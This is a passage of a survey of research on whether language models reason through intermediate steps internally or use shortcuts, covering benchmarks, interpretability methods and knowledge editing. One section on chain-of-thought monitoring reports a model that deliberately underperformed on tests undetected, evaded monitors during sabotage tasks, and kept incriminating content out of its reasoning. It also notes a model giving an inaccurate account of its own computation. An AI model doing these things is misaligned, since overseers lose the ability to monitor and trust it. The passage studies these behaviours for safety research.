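It isn't clear why a model can combine an invented fact with a real one but not two invented ones. Balesni and colleagues suspect that when a model learns "Russ is married to Hay", it learns to produce Hay as an answer, but in an internal form that it can't use to look up further facts. This could fit the success with Scala, because that word appeared many times in pre-training as both an answer and a subject. They describe the contrast as surprising and didn't test this explanation.

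The first version of Balesni and colleagues' paper emphasized the models' complete failure on two-hop questions about separately learned facts. The revised version gives equal weight to the risk that an artificial setup can make a model look less capable than it is. Training on thirty wordings of the same fact imitates pre-training poorly, because in pre-training a model encounters a typical entity in many different facts. Each bridge entity in the invented data had exactly two atomic facts and one two-hop question, so training may have put little pressure on the models to learn a general method instead of memorizing each answer.

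### Later models

Models have improved a great deal since 2024. A test from January 2026 asks, for instance, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year you get by adding the atomic number of rubidium to 1900. Probably very little text mentions rubidium alongside that author, although this is a judgment about the questions and not the result of a corpus search. A model that gave the most common answer to each type of question would score below 5%. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. All models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

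The best scores depended on filler tokens, which are meaningless extra tokens, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer:

| Model | Two-hop | Two-hop with filler | Three-hop | Three-hop with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so filler gives it more computation before it has to answer, even though the filler contains no information. A gain from filler is modest evidence against a shortcut, since a model that had only memorized a link between rubidium and the author would presumably gain little from the extra computation. Models from before 2024 could not use filler this way, according to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, but filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on a set of competition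 mathematics problems from 45% to 51%. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on three synthetic reasoning tasks and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, which varied with the model and the filler.

The Gemini figures are less certain than the others. Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning, so the tester had to start the model's answer for it and count any response containing reasoning as wrong. The service that relayed the responses may not have reported all of the reasoning. The tester put the chance of a significant overestimate from a problem like this at a bit less than 10%. That estimate seems reasonable, because a model writing out unreported steps should also have done well on four-hop questions. The limit of 20 tokens per response also left little room for such steps.

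The scores also depended on which facts the questions used, as they did with countries and years in SOCRATES. On a subset of questions about more familiar facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Many questions in the newer test have a year as the intermediate answer, so the results still suggest progress on one of the weak points that Yang and colleagues found.

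GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, goes further still. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports its results on a broad set of tasks that it had to answer without written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT). On one task, N-hop lookup, with chains of up to ten hops, Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly, while the earlier GPT-5.5 answered 63% correctly.

Subramani made up 24 puzzles and gave them to Astra and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, telling them to answer on the very first token. OpenAI's interface reported that neither model had used any reasoning tokens. Four of the puzzles ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one whose name is on Belgrade's international airport, but each puzzle starts further back along the chain. One names Belgrade, while another describes it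 as the last national capital downstream on the Danube. The other two describe the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and Ulm as the city where Albert Einstein was born:

| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

All four have the same answer, so a model that favored a particular element would have done equally well on each. Astra's decline is more consistent with a model that works through the chain and sometimes makes a mistake. Einstein's birthplace is well known, but adding it cut the score by two thirds, which suggests that the chain's length caused the difficulty.

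The 20% calls for some caution because most inventors' surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that lost track of the chain could still give the right element fairly often. Subramani calls the study unsystematic and accepts that Astra may have skipped some steps, though he considers this unlikely for most of the questions. Nobody has published a co-occurrence check for these puzzles, but a text connecting Ulm to the right element seems unlikely.

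### Changing the question

Subramani's puzzles are versions of one question. Researchers can test for shortcuts in other kinds of reasoning the same way, by changing something about a problem and checking whether the model's answer changes when it should and otherwise stays the same.

In mathematics, the usual worry is that the test problems were in the model's training data. GSM1k is a set of school word problems that researchers wrote from scratch to resemble those in a popular older collection. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra got 97% of them right without written steps, and GPT-5.5 got 84%. Unless the new problems have also appeared in training text, the models can't have relied mainly on remembered answers. They could still have used a shortcut that works for a whole type of problem, like the one Lin and colleagues found for chains of additions and subtractions.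 Detecting such a shortcut requires changing the structure of the problem, not just the numbers.

A more targeted method is the counterfactual edit, in which researchers remove a suspected cue from an input but keep the meaning that determines the right answer. If the model's prediction changes, the model was using the cue. Researchers first have to identify a cue to test, and writing the edits by hand is slow. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both steps for text classifiers.

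One of their tasks was natural language inference, with models trained on MNLI, the dataset from which models learned the word-overlap shortcut that HANS exposed. In MNLI, the odds that the second sentence contradicts the first are nearly three times as high when the word "never" appears (an odds ratio of 2.86). A model trained on MNLI may or may not rely on this correlation.

A language model reads unlabeled examples and proposes surface patterns, writing each one as a short function that returns true or false for any input. The researchers keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. They then look at examples where a pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. For instance, a model that relies on the word "never" to predict contradiction will predict it too often on these examples.

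For patterns that pass this check, GPT-4o rewrites examples with as few changes as possible to remove the pattern. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the relationship between the sentences is the same. If $x$ is the original example, $x'$ is the edited one and $y$ is the label associated with the pattern, the effect of the edit is

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x)$$

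Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model uses the pattern if the average $\Delta p$ over many examples is clearly below zero, meaning that removing the pattern makes the model less likely to predict the label.

Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa. BERT relied on patterns associated with contradiction that RoBERTa did not rely on, even though both had trained on MNLI. This agrees with Elazar and colleagues' finding, for factual associations, that two models can learn different shortcuts from the same text. On a sentiment task, the process found no patterns that the models used. As a further check, Ravuru and Srivastava tried to remove the models' reliance on the patterns. This improved accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 percentage points, while doing the same with the unused sentiment patterns didn't help.

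The method could attribute one pattern's effect to another, harmless pattern, because GPT-4o normally removes all the suspected patterns in an example together. The results also depend on a language model's judgment that an edit has kept the meaning. The method works best when the input contains everything relevant to the answer. Rewording the Olympic question would not remove the link between the Games and Asia, because that link is in the model's memory.

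### Why written reasoning may not show the route

Researchers can't rely on a model's chain of thought to reveal shortcuts, because it shows one route to the answer and the model may have used another. A model with a direct link from the Games to Asia could write "Japan" as an intermediate step because explanations usually include one, yet it would have answered "Asia" anyway. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed this kind of mismatch when it gave an inaccurate account of how it had added two numbers.

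Yang and colleagues found almost no questions that a model answered correctly without written steps but got wrong with them. So a model that writes out the steps for a question about a university's national anthem and gets it right may not have needed them. GPT-4o clearly did need them on questions with a year as the bridge, which it nearly always got wrong without them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers also seem to have depended on its written steps, because when it got a question wrong despite writing them out, it had named the wrong bridge entity 96% of the time. A chain of thought is therefore most trustworthy on problems that the model could not have solved without it.

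Internal reasoning also matters for AI safety, because developers monitor models for harmful plans partly by reading their chains of thought. A monitor can't read reasoning that a model does internally, so it is useful to know how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured this in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, using 43 sets of tasks and 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). They estimated how long each task takes a person, then found the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. This length was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and had doubled roughly every year since 2019. At that rate, it would reach about seven minutes by 2028.

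Astra seems to have passed that point already. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates its time horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra got nearly everything right on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, which left too few hard tasks to find its limit. To compensate, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail them all. Without that assumption, the best estimate is 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. Dropping the sets Astra had mastered instead lowers the estimate to about nine minutes. All of these estimates are above GPT-5.5's three minutes, so it is much clearer that the time horizon has increased than by how much.

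These figures measure how much thinking a model could do unseen, not how much it does. They also measure more than reasoning. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks involve factual recall, and a model with a good shortcut would seem to have a longer horizon than it has. Subramani found that Astra still fails some multi-hop puzzles that a person who knows the facts would solve in less than two minutes.

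The cause of Astra's improvement is uncertain. According to press reports, Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through some of its layers more than once. Subramani suspects that this avoids the problem of facts stored in the wrong order by giving the model several chances to look up a fact. Raschka points out that reusing layers alone does not stop a model from writing out its reasoning, and that a larger ordinary model would also do more computation internally. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design further, until nobody could follow their models' reasoning.

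OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests undetected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary text, and suggests that the risk may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

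Tests with two-hop questions can't show how serious this is. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model planning something harmful might have most of the relevant facts in its context, or know them far better than it knows trivia about composers and prizes. They recommend testing monitors directly, by having a model attempt harmful tasks while another model reads its chain of thought.

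## Looking for the intermediate step inside the model

Even when the question is unfamiliar, a correct answer is only indirect evidence of how a model reached it. Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can look for the intermediate step. If a model answers the Olympic question by way of Japan, the network should represent Japan while processing the question, and replacing that representation with one of France should change the answer to Europe. If the model relies on a direct link between the Games and Asia, the network may not represent Japan, or the representation may not affect the answer.

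### Reading a state and changing it

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in the text, and every layer updates these states. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, while multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately. In a question like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the two most important positions are the end of "Imagine", where the model has enough information to identify John Lennon, and the last token of the question, where it has to produce Yoko Ono.

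Decoding translates a hidden state into words. The simplest tool, the logit lens, treats a state from the middle of the network as if it were the final one and calculates which token the model would predict from it. A newer tool, Patchscopes, copies the state into a different prompt. This prompt contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a blank for another name. The state fills the blank, and the model writes the description. If the model describes John Lennon, the state contained enough information to identify him.

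Decoding shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. A model might represent Japan only because Japan is associated with the Games, and still answer from the direct link. Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information by copying a state from one run into another and checking whether the answer changes. For the Olympic question, researchers could copy in a state from a question about an event in France. If "Asia" becomes "Europe", that state affects the answer. But a hidden state holds many things at once, so the copied one may have contained "Europe" as well as "France". And if the answer stays the same, the model may still have had the replaced information at another position.

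### Evidence for both hops

Nine months before the SOCRATES paper, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, February 2024) looked for each hop separately in three of Meta's LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

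For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the song title. Their recall score is the log probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name:

$$\text{EntRec}^l = \log \text{softmax}\left(\text{LayerNorm}(x^l)\,W_U\right)_{\text{Stevie}}$$

Here $x^l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts a final state into a score for every token. They compared this score with the score for a prompt about "Thriller", which has a different singer. In the best layer, recall of the intermediate entity, such as Stevie Wonder, was higher for the prompt that referred to it in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, compared with 50% by chance.

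This could mean only that the models associate a song with its singer. The researchers therefore also kept the song and changed the relation from "the singer of" to "a plagiarist of". The original wording still gave higher recall in 63% to 76% of cases, so recall depended partly on the relation.

To test the second hop, the researchers shifted the hidden state in the direction that most increased recall of Stevie Wonder. They then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 61% to 65% of cases, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Both hops succeeded on the same prompt in up to 46% of cases for the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance.

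These rates count any change in the right direction, however small, and come from whichever layer gave the highest figure. But the researchers examined one layer at a time and may have missed reasoning spread over several, so they regard the results as a possible lower bound. They also say that the two-hop route they measured may not be the one that mainly determines the answer. This caveat is important for research on shortcuts because they had not screened the prompts for co-occurrence, as Yang and colleagues later did for SOCRATES. A model could therefore have recalled Stevie Wonder and still taken the answer from a direct link.

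Results varied widely by question type. In the largest model, both hops succeeded on more than 64% of prompts for 12 of the 52 types. One of the most reliable types was about the national anthem of the country led by a given president, with rates of 66% to 82% across all three models. The bridge entity in these questions is a country, and models also handled country bridges best in SOCRATES.

### Finding the bridge too late

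In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) asked why models fail two-hop questions when they know both facts. They built 82,020 questions and removed those that a model could answer from an incomplete version, such as "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". In six LLaMA and Pythia models, they compared the questions each model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

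Using Patchscopes, the researchers found the bridge entity at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly in early layers. The answer appeared in later layers, at the last token. When LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 9 on average and the answer between layers 13 and 14. The researchers also blocked the last token's attention to "Imagine" for seven layers at a time to see whether the model's answer changed. With this test and two decoding checks combined, they found signs that information had passed between the two positions in 71% to 97% of cases.

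In their experiments, Patchscopes found the answer at the last token for only 71% to 86% of correctly answered questions, even though the model went on to produce the answer every time. Failing to find a bridge entity with Patchscopes is therefore weak evidence that the entity is absent.

Biran and colleagues suspected that the models often identified the bridge only after passing the layers that store the second fact. They tested this with a method called back-patching. They saved a state from a later layer, ran the question again and inserted the state at an earlier layer, so that it passed through some layers twice. This corrected the answers to between 32% and 66% of the questions the models had got wrong, depending on the model and the position.

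The 66% probably includes some lucky successes, because a question counted as repaired if any combination of source and target layer gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 combinations. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, since only some combinations work and nobody knows in advance which. The timing evidence is mixed. The bridge appeared later in failed questions than in successful ones for four of the six models (around layer 12 instead of 9 in LLaMA 3 8B), but slightly earlier for the other two.

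*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* supports the general idea. It found signs that transformers have to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions latently, but not when they can write out the steps. This makes sense if the model needs one copy of the fact for each hop.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) used decoding and patching on an eight-layer transformer they trained on invented facts. For facts the model had practised combining, the bridge could be decoded by about layer 5, and patching showed that the states there affected the answer. For facts it had never combined, the bridge appeared only from about layer 7, and the answer never appeared.

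The late arrival of the intermediate step can't be the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues trained facts into Llama's layers in the right order, and the model still failed to combine them.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined a single two-hop prompt in much more detail. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence, since plenty of text mentions Dallas and Austin together.

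Their method is called circuit tracing. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers, made of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the method produces a graph of how features influence each other. The researchers drop the weak connections and group similar features by hand.

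In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that push the model to name a capital. Together, these features led to "Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that genuine two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" a shortcut.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features made Claude name other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is very close to the ideal test for the Olympic question, and it is cleaner than copying a whole hidden state because the researchers inserted only the features they had linked to California.

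The swap shows that the route through Texas can determine the answer. It doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers reduced the Texas features well below their usual level and chose how strongly to activate the new ones. The direct link might supply much of Claude's usual confidence in "Austin" even though an intervention this strong overrides it.

Circuit tracing also misses a good deal. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are a biased sample because they are successes. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly. According to a follow-up post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the graphs leave out the computations in attention layers. A graph can therefore show that Dallas influenced the end of the prompt without explaining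 why the model attended to Dallas. Even if a graph contains no direct connection, the model may still have a shortcut that the method failed to capture.

### When the answer appears before the bridge

If a model works through a chain of facts in order, the bridge should appear in earlier layers than the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this on questions with up to four hops, using GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They chose questions for which the model knew every individual fact and also got the full question right. With Patchscopes, they found the first layer at which they could read the first bridge entity (at the end of the head entity's name) and the first at which they could read the answer (at the last token). These are the averages for Llama 3 8B:

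| Hops | First bridge readable from layer | Answer readable from layer | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

The last column covers only questions where both entities were readable, which left 116 four-hop questions. Liu and colleagues call the reversed order layer-order inversion. It matters because the model can't have derived an answer already present at layer 4 from the first bridge if it doesn't identify that bridge until layer 5.

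The evidence for this is less clear than the table suggests. On average, the answer appeared before the first bridge only in Llama's four-hop questions. For GPT-J's four-hop questions, the bridge appeared at layer 5.4 and the answer at 9.5. Patchscopes is also noisy in early layers, where it often produces common country and city names that can match the right answer by accident. Discarding the 90% of outputs least similar to the question reduced Llama's four-hop gap from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the filter. The bridge may also have been present before Patchscopes could detect it.

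Liu and colleagues then tested whether the early information affected the answer. They replaced individual states with ones from a run in which they had added random noise to the head entity, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, early states near the end of the question mattered more than those at the head entity, especially in longer chains. These states mattered much less in Llama, the model with the clearest inversion.

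Liu and colleagues suggest that a model's answer comes from a mixture of routes. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{answer}) \approx P(\text{steps})\,P(\text{answer} \mid \text{steps}) + P(\text{direct})\,P(\text{answer} \mid \text{direct}) + \dots$$

The first term is step-by-step reasoning and the second is direct recall, which they compare to intuition. The remaining terms cover any other routes. A shortcut is then a case where direct recall determines the answer. This fits the Dallas example, where both routes were active. Direct recall could also explain some of the inversion, because the study didn't screen out questions whose head and answer entities often appear together.

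Their account also offers a different explanation of why back-patching works. Moving a late state to an early layer may strengthen an existing hint of the answer, instead of giving the model time for a second hop. Biran and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since they could already read the right answer at the last token in 33% to 65% of the failed questions. Back-patching alone can't show which explanation is right.

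### A score for telling the routes apart

Models may use both routes. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, developed a score for which one a model relies on for a given question. They first sorted questions by how the model behaved. A question went into the shortcut group if the model could still answer it with the subject or a relation missing. It went into the reasoning group if the model could not do this, the question had only one possible answer, and the model named the right bridge entity when it wrote out its steps. For LLaMA 2 7B, 1,878 of 4,728 questions went into the shortcut group and 328 into the reasoning group.

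They then used the logit lens to list the 1,000 most probable tokens at the end of the head entity's name, and calculated the share of these that also appear in Wikipedia passages about the bridge entity. The top tokens for "Machu Picchu", for example, include "Peru". In the reasoning group, this share rose in the middle layers. In the shortcut group, the hidden states lacked this information about the bridge entity and resembled those for single-hop questions. Using a score based on these shares, the Attribute Rate Ratio, they could put about 90% of questions in the right group.

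The 90% figure measures agreement with the researchers' own labels. For LLaMA 2 7B, more than half the questions fitted neither group, and these are probably the hardest to classify. The labels also depend partly on the model's chain of thought, which may not show how it reaches an answer when it responds immediately. The score is therefore best seen as a quick substitute for the behavioral tests. The more interesting result is that the two groups, which were defined by behavior, also differ inside the model.

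### A false success at 80 hops

Measurements inside a model can also expose a shortcut that tests of its answers miss. In another experiment, Kohli and colleagues trained small looped transformers, which reuse their layers, on invented entities and relations. Given a head entity and a list of relations, the model had to name the entity at the end of the chain. After training on chains of up to 40 hops, several models did well on chains of 80. This looked like excellent out-of-distribution reasoning, but it would have required the models to resolve several hops in a single layer.

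The researchers checked this result with activation patching. They took a 60-hop question that ended in a particular sequence of relations and a random question of the same length. At each position and layer, they replaced the first question's state with the second's and measured how much this changed the right answer's lead over its closest competitor. The large effects were all near the end of the question. If the model had been following the whole chain, changes near the beginning should also have disrupted the answer. Instead, it was predicting the answer from the last few relations.

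The last few relations in a chain can be enough to determine where it ends. Suppose there are four entities, numbered 1 to 4. Relation A leads from 1 and 2 to 2, and from 3 and 4 to 4. Relation B leads from both 2 and 4 to 3. Any chain that ends with A and then B must finish at 3, wherever it began. A longer chain gives different paths more chances to merge like this, so it can be as easy as a short one.

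Kohli and colleagues removed the shortcut by making each relation a permutation, which means that it leads from every entity to a different one. If $\pi_r$ is the permutation for relation $r$, the atomic facts are

$$(e_i,\; r,\; e_{\pi_r(i)})$$

Two paths that take the same relation from different entities can now never merge. If all a model knows is the last few relations, any of the 200 entities could still be the answer. (Looped models trained on the new data still solved longer chains than they had trained on.)

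The patching evidence comes from a single 60-hop example, but it led the researchers to a flaw in the data that explains the result. The 80-hop test was out-of-distribution in length, but the researchers had built its long chains from the same relations as the short ones, so it was still in-distribution for the shortcut.

### Arithmetic without a single method

Looking for a bridge entity works only if researchers know which intermediate step to expect. Arithmetic is harder to study this way because there are many ways to do a calculation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =", using only prompts that the models answered correctly.

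They began with activation patching, replacing parts of the model's activity with activity from an unrelated sum such as "21 + 17 =". This identified a circuit, the small set of components that matter for arithmetic. To check that they had found enough of it, they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity across all the arithmetic prompts. They then measured faithfulness:

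$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

$NL$ is the model's score for the right answer divided by its highest score for any answer. It is measured with only the circuit $c$ intact, with the whole model $M$ intact, and with every component replaced by its average ($\emptyset$). On average, the circuit scored 0.96, where 1 would match the full model.

The researchers then looked at individual neurons within the circuit. Most of these arithmetic neurons respond to a pattern in the numbers, unlike the "knowledge neurons" that earlier work had tied to particular facts. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond to a pattern in only one of the two numbers. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the top-scoring answer. About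 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the arithmetic right.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a general algorithm nor memorise each sum. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one simple rule. A neuron counted as a match if the prompts that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule covered, so the rules describe many neurons only roughly.

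The researchers trained classifiers to read the answer from Llama's hidden states, and these began to succeed at layer 16, halfway through the network. This shows where the answer forms, but decoding alone would not have revealed that many partial rules produced it.

Whether the bag of heuristics is a reasoning shortcut depends on how well the rules cover the possible sums. If the rules overlap enough to identify the right answer for every pair of numbers in a given range, the model is as accurate there as one that follows the usual method. The two models would give different answers only on sums where too few rules apply or where the rules favor a wrong answer.

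## Editing experiments and other corrections after pre-training

Retraining a language model every time a fact changes would cost too much, so researchers have developed knowledge editing, a set of methods for changing individual facts in a trained model. Editing also provides a test for the Olympic shortcut. A model that still answers "Asia" after researchers change the host country to France may be relying on a direct link. Edited models fail most questions that depend on a changed fact, but a shortcut is only one possible reason.

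### How an edit changes one fact

The simplest way to edit a fact is to fine-tune the model on a sentence that states the new version. ROME and MEMIT, two widely used methods, make a more targeted change. They treat an MLP layer as a kind of lookup table. The hidden state at the last token of the subject ("Games") is the key, and the layer's output for that key carries the model's stored information about the subject.

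ROME first picks a layer where changing this hidden state strongly affects the answer. It then searches for an output that would make the model say "France", and changes the layer's weights so that the key produces that output. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, write the last step for this family of methods as

$$\Delta^* = \arg\min_{\Delta}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert (W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\rVert_2 + \lambda\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+u}\lVert (W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\rVert_2\right)$$

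$W$ is the layer's weight matrix, $\Delta$ is the change to it, $k_i$ is a key and $m_i$ is the output it should produce. The first sum covers the $n$ new facts. The second covers $u$ samples of other text, for which $m_i$ is the output the layer already gives, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method favors keeping those outputs unchanged. ROME changes one layer, while MEMIT spreads the change over several and can insert thousands of facts at once. MEND trains a separate network that turns an ordinary fine-tuning step into a more limited change to the weights.

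*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), which introduced MEND, calls an editor reliable if the edited model gives the new answer to the edited question. The editor generalizes if the model gives the right answer to equivalent questions, and it is local if answers to unrelated questions stay the same. An edited model could meet all three conditions and still answer that Games held in France will take place in Asia.

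### Testing whether dependent answers change

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built *MQuAKE* to test this. They took chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, kept only those in which GPT-J could recall every fact, and changed one or more facts in each chain. They used ChatGPT to write three wordings of each multi-hop question. One question is where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The real answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and works for Pixar, which is based there. The edits make James Watt the creator and move the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing, so the answer becomes Beijing.

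The full set has 9,218 questions with invented changes like these and 1,868 with real ones, such as a new head of government. Most research uses a sample of 3,000 from the first group. These are the results for GPT-J, where a question counts as correct if the model gets any of the three wordings right:

| Editing method | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop questions correct | Multi-hop questions correct with written steps |
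|---|---|---|---|
| None (original facts) | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

With MEMIT, the model could state nearly all the new facts but answered only 7% of the questions that depended on them. A direct link between the head and answer entities could explain some of these failures. It doesn't easily explain the last column, where no method reached 20% even when the model wrote out its steps, because such a model should write the new fact and continue from there.

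If researchers insert the edits for all 3,000 test questions at once, an edit meant for one question can change the right answer to another. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that this made 998 of the 3,000 reference answers wrong, and Zhong and colleagues released a corrected sample in September 2024. This problem doesn't affect the results in the table, because they come from editing the model for one question at a time.

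### The case for shortcuts

Ju and colleagues used the 3,000 questions to estimate how many of the failures come from shortcuts. They first counted how often the head entity and the original answer appear together in Wikipedia. More than two thirds of the pairs appeared together at least once, and some did so more than 10,000 times. Counts from a sample of Dolma with about 10 billion tokens showed a similar pattern (a correlation of 0.74). Some of the counts look too high. For example, they report that Fanta and Atlanta, where its manufacturer has its headquarters, appear together 25,834 times in Wikipedia. The search may have matched "Fanta" inside words such as "fantasy".

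They then looked for signs of shortcuts inside GPT-J with an existing method called Knowledge Neurons. It estimates how much each neuron in the MLP layers contributes to the right answer:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \frac{\bar{w}}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P\left(\frac{k}{m}\bar{w}\right)}{\partial w}$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activity, and $P$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has the activity shown in brackets. The method raises the neuron's activity from zero to its normal level in $m = 20$ steps and adds up the effects. If this raises the probability of "Asia" from 0.3 to 0.6, the neuron scores about 0.3. Ju and colleagues counted neurons scoring above 0.2 as crucial.

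A model that answers a two-hop question by combining two facts should use many of the neurons it uses to answer the two single-hop questions. They measured this overlap as

$$O = \frac{|N_{\text{single}} \cap N_{\text{multi}}|}{|N_{\text{single}}|}$$

where $N_{\text{single}}$ is the set of crucial neurons for the single-hop questions and $N_{\text{multi}}$ the set for the multi-hop question. A low overlap would suggest a shortcut. When GPT-J answered immediately, the overlap was 2.9% for questions whose head and answer entities appeared together more than ten times, and 3.4% for the rest. When it wrote out its steps, the figures were 3.5% and 3.6%.

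The differences are in the direction Ju and colleagues predicted, but they are very small. The overlap could hardly have exceeded 10% even if the model had used no shortcuts, because the single-hop questions together activated about ten times as many neurons as the multi-hop question. Written steps also put the bridge entity into the text before the answer, which could raise the overlap whether or not the model would otherwise have taken a shortcut.

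Ju and colleagues edited GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B with MEND, ROME and MEMIT, and sorted the failures into three groups. In the first, the model had not learned all the edited facts. In the second, it answered every single-hop question correctly but gave the old answer to the multi-hop question, which they count as a shortcut failure. The third group contained all other wrong answers.

Depending on the model and method, between 14.6% and 24.1% of questions had a shortcut failure in at least one of the three wordings, and between 9% and 12% had one in all three. Models gave other wrong answers on 39% to 58% of questions, so shortcuts can't be the main reason that edited models fail this test. Questions on which the model kept the old answer in all three wordings tended to have head and answer entities that appeared together more often. We would expect this from a learned shortcut, although the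 fame of the entities could also contribute.

### Erasing the shortcut

If a direct link keeps the old answer in place, removing the link should help. For questions whose head and answer entities appeared together more than ten times, Ju and colleagues found the neurons that were crucial in all three wordings of the multi-hop question and set them to zero. These are the shares of questions with at least one success, and with at least one shortcut failure, before and after erasing:

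| Model and editing method | Success before | Success after | Shortcut failure before | Shortcut failure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 29.2% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 25.4% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 13.7% | 15.8% | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 12.5% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 22.1% |
| LLaMA-2, MEND | 25.0% | 23.8% | 31.1% | 21.5% |
| LLaMA-2, ROME | 17.7% | 19.2% | 32.1% | 25.4% |
| LLaMA-2, MEMIT | 17.5% | 20.1% | 29.3% | 22.1% |

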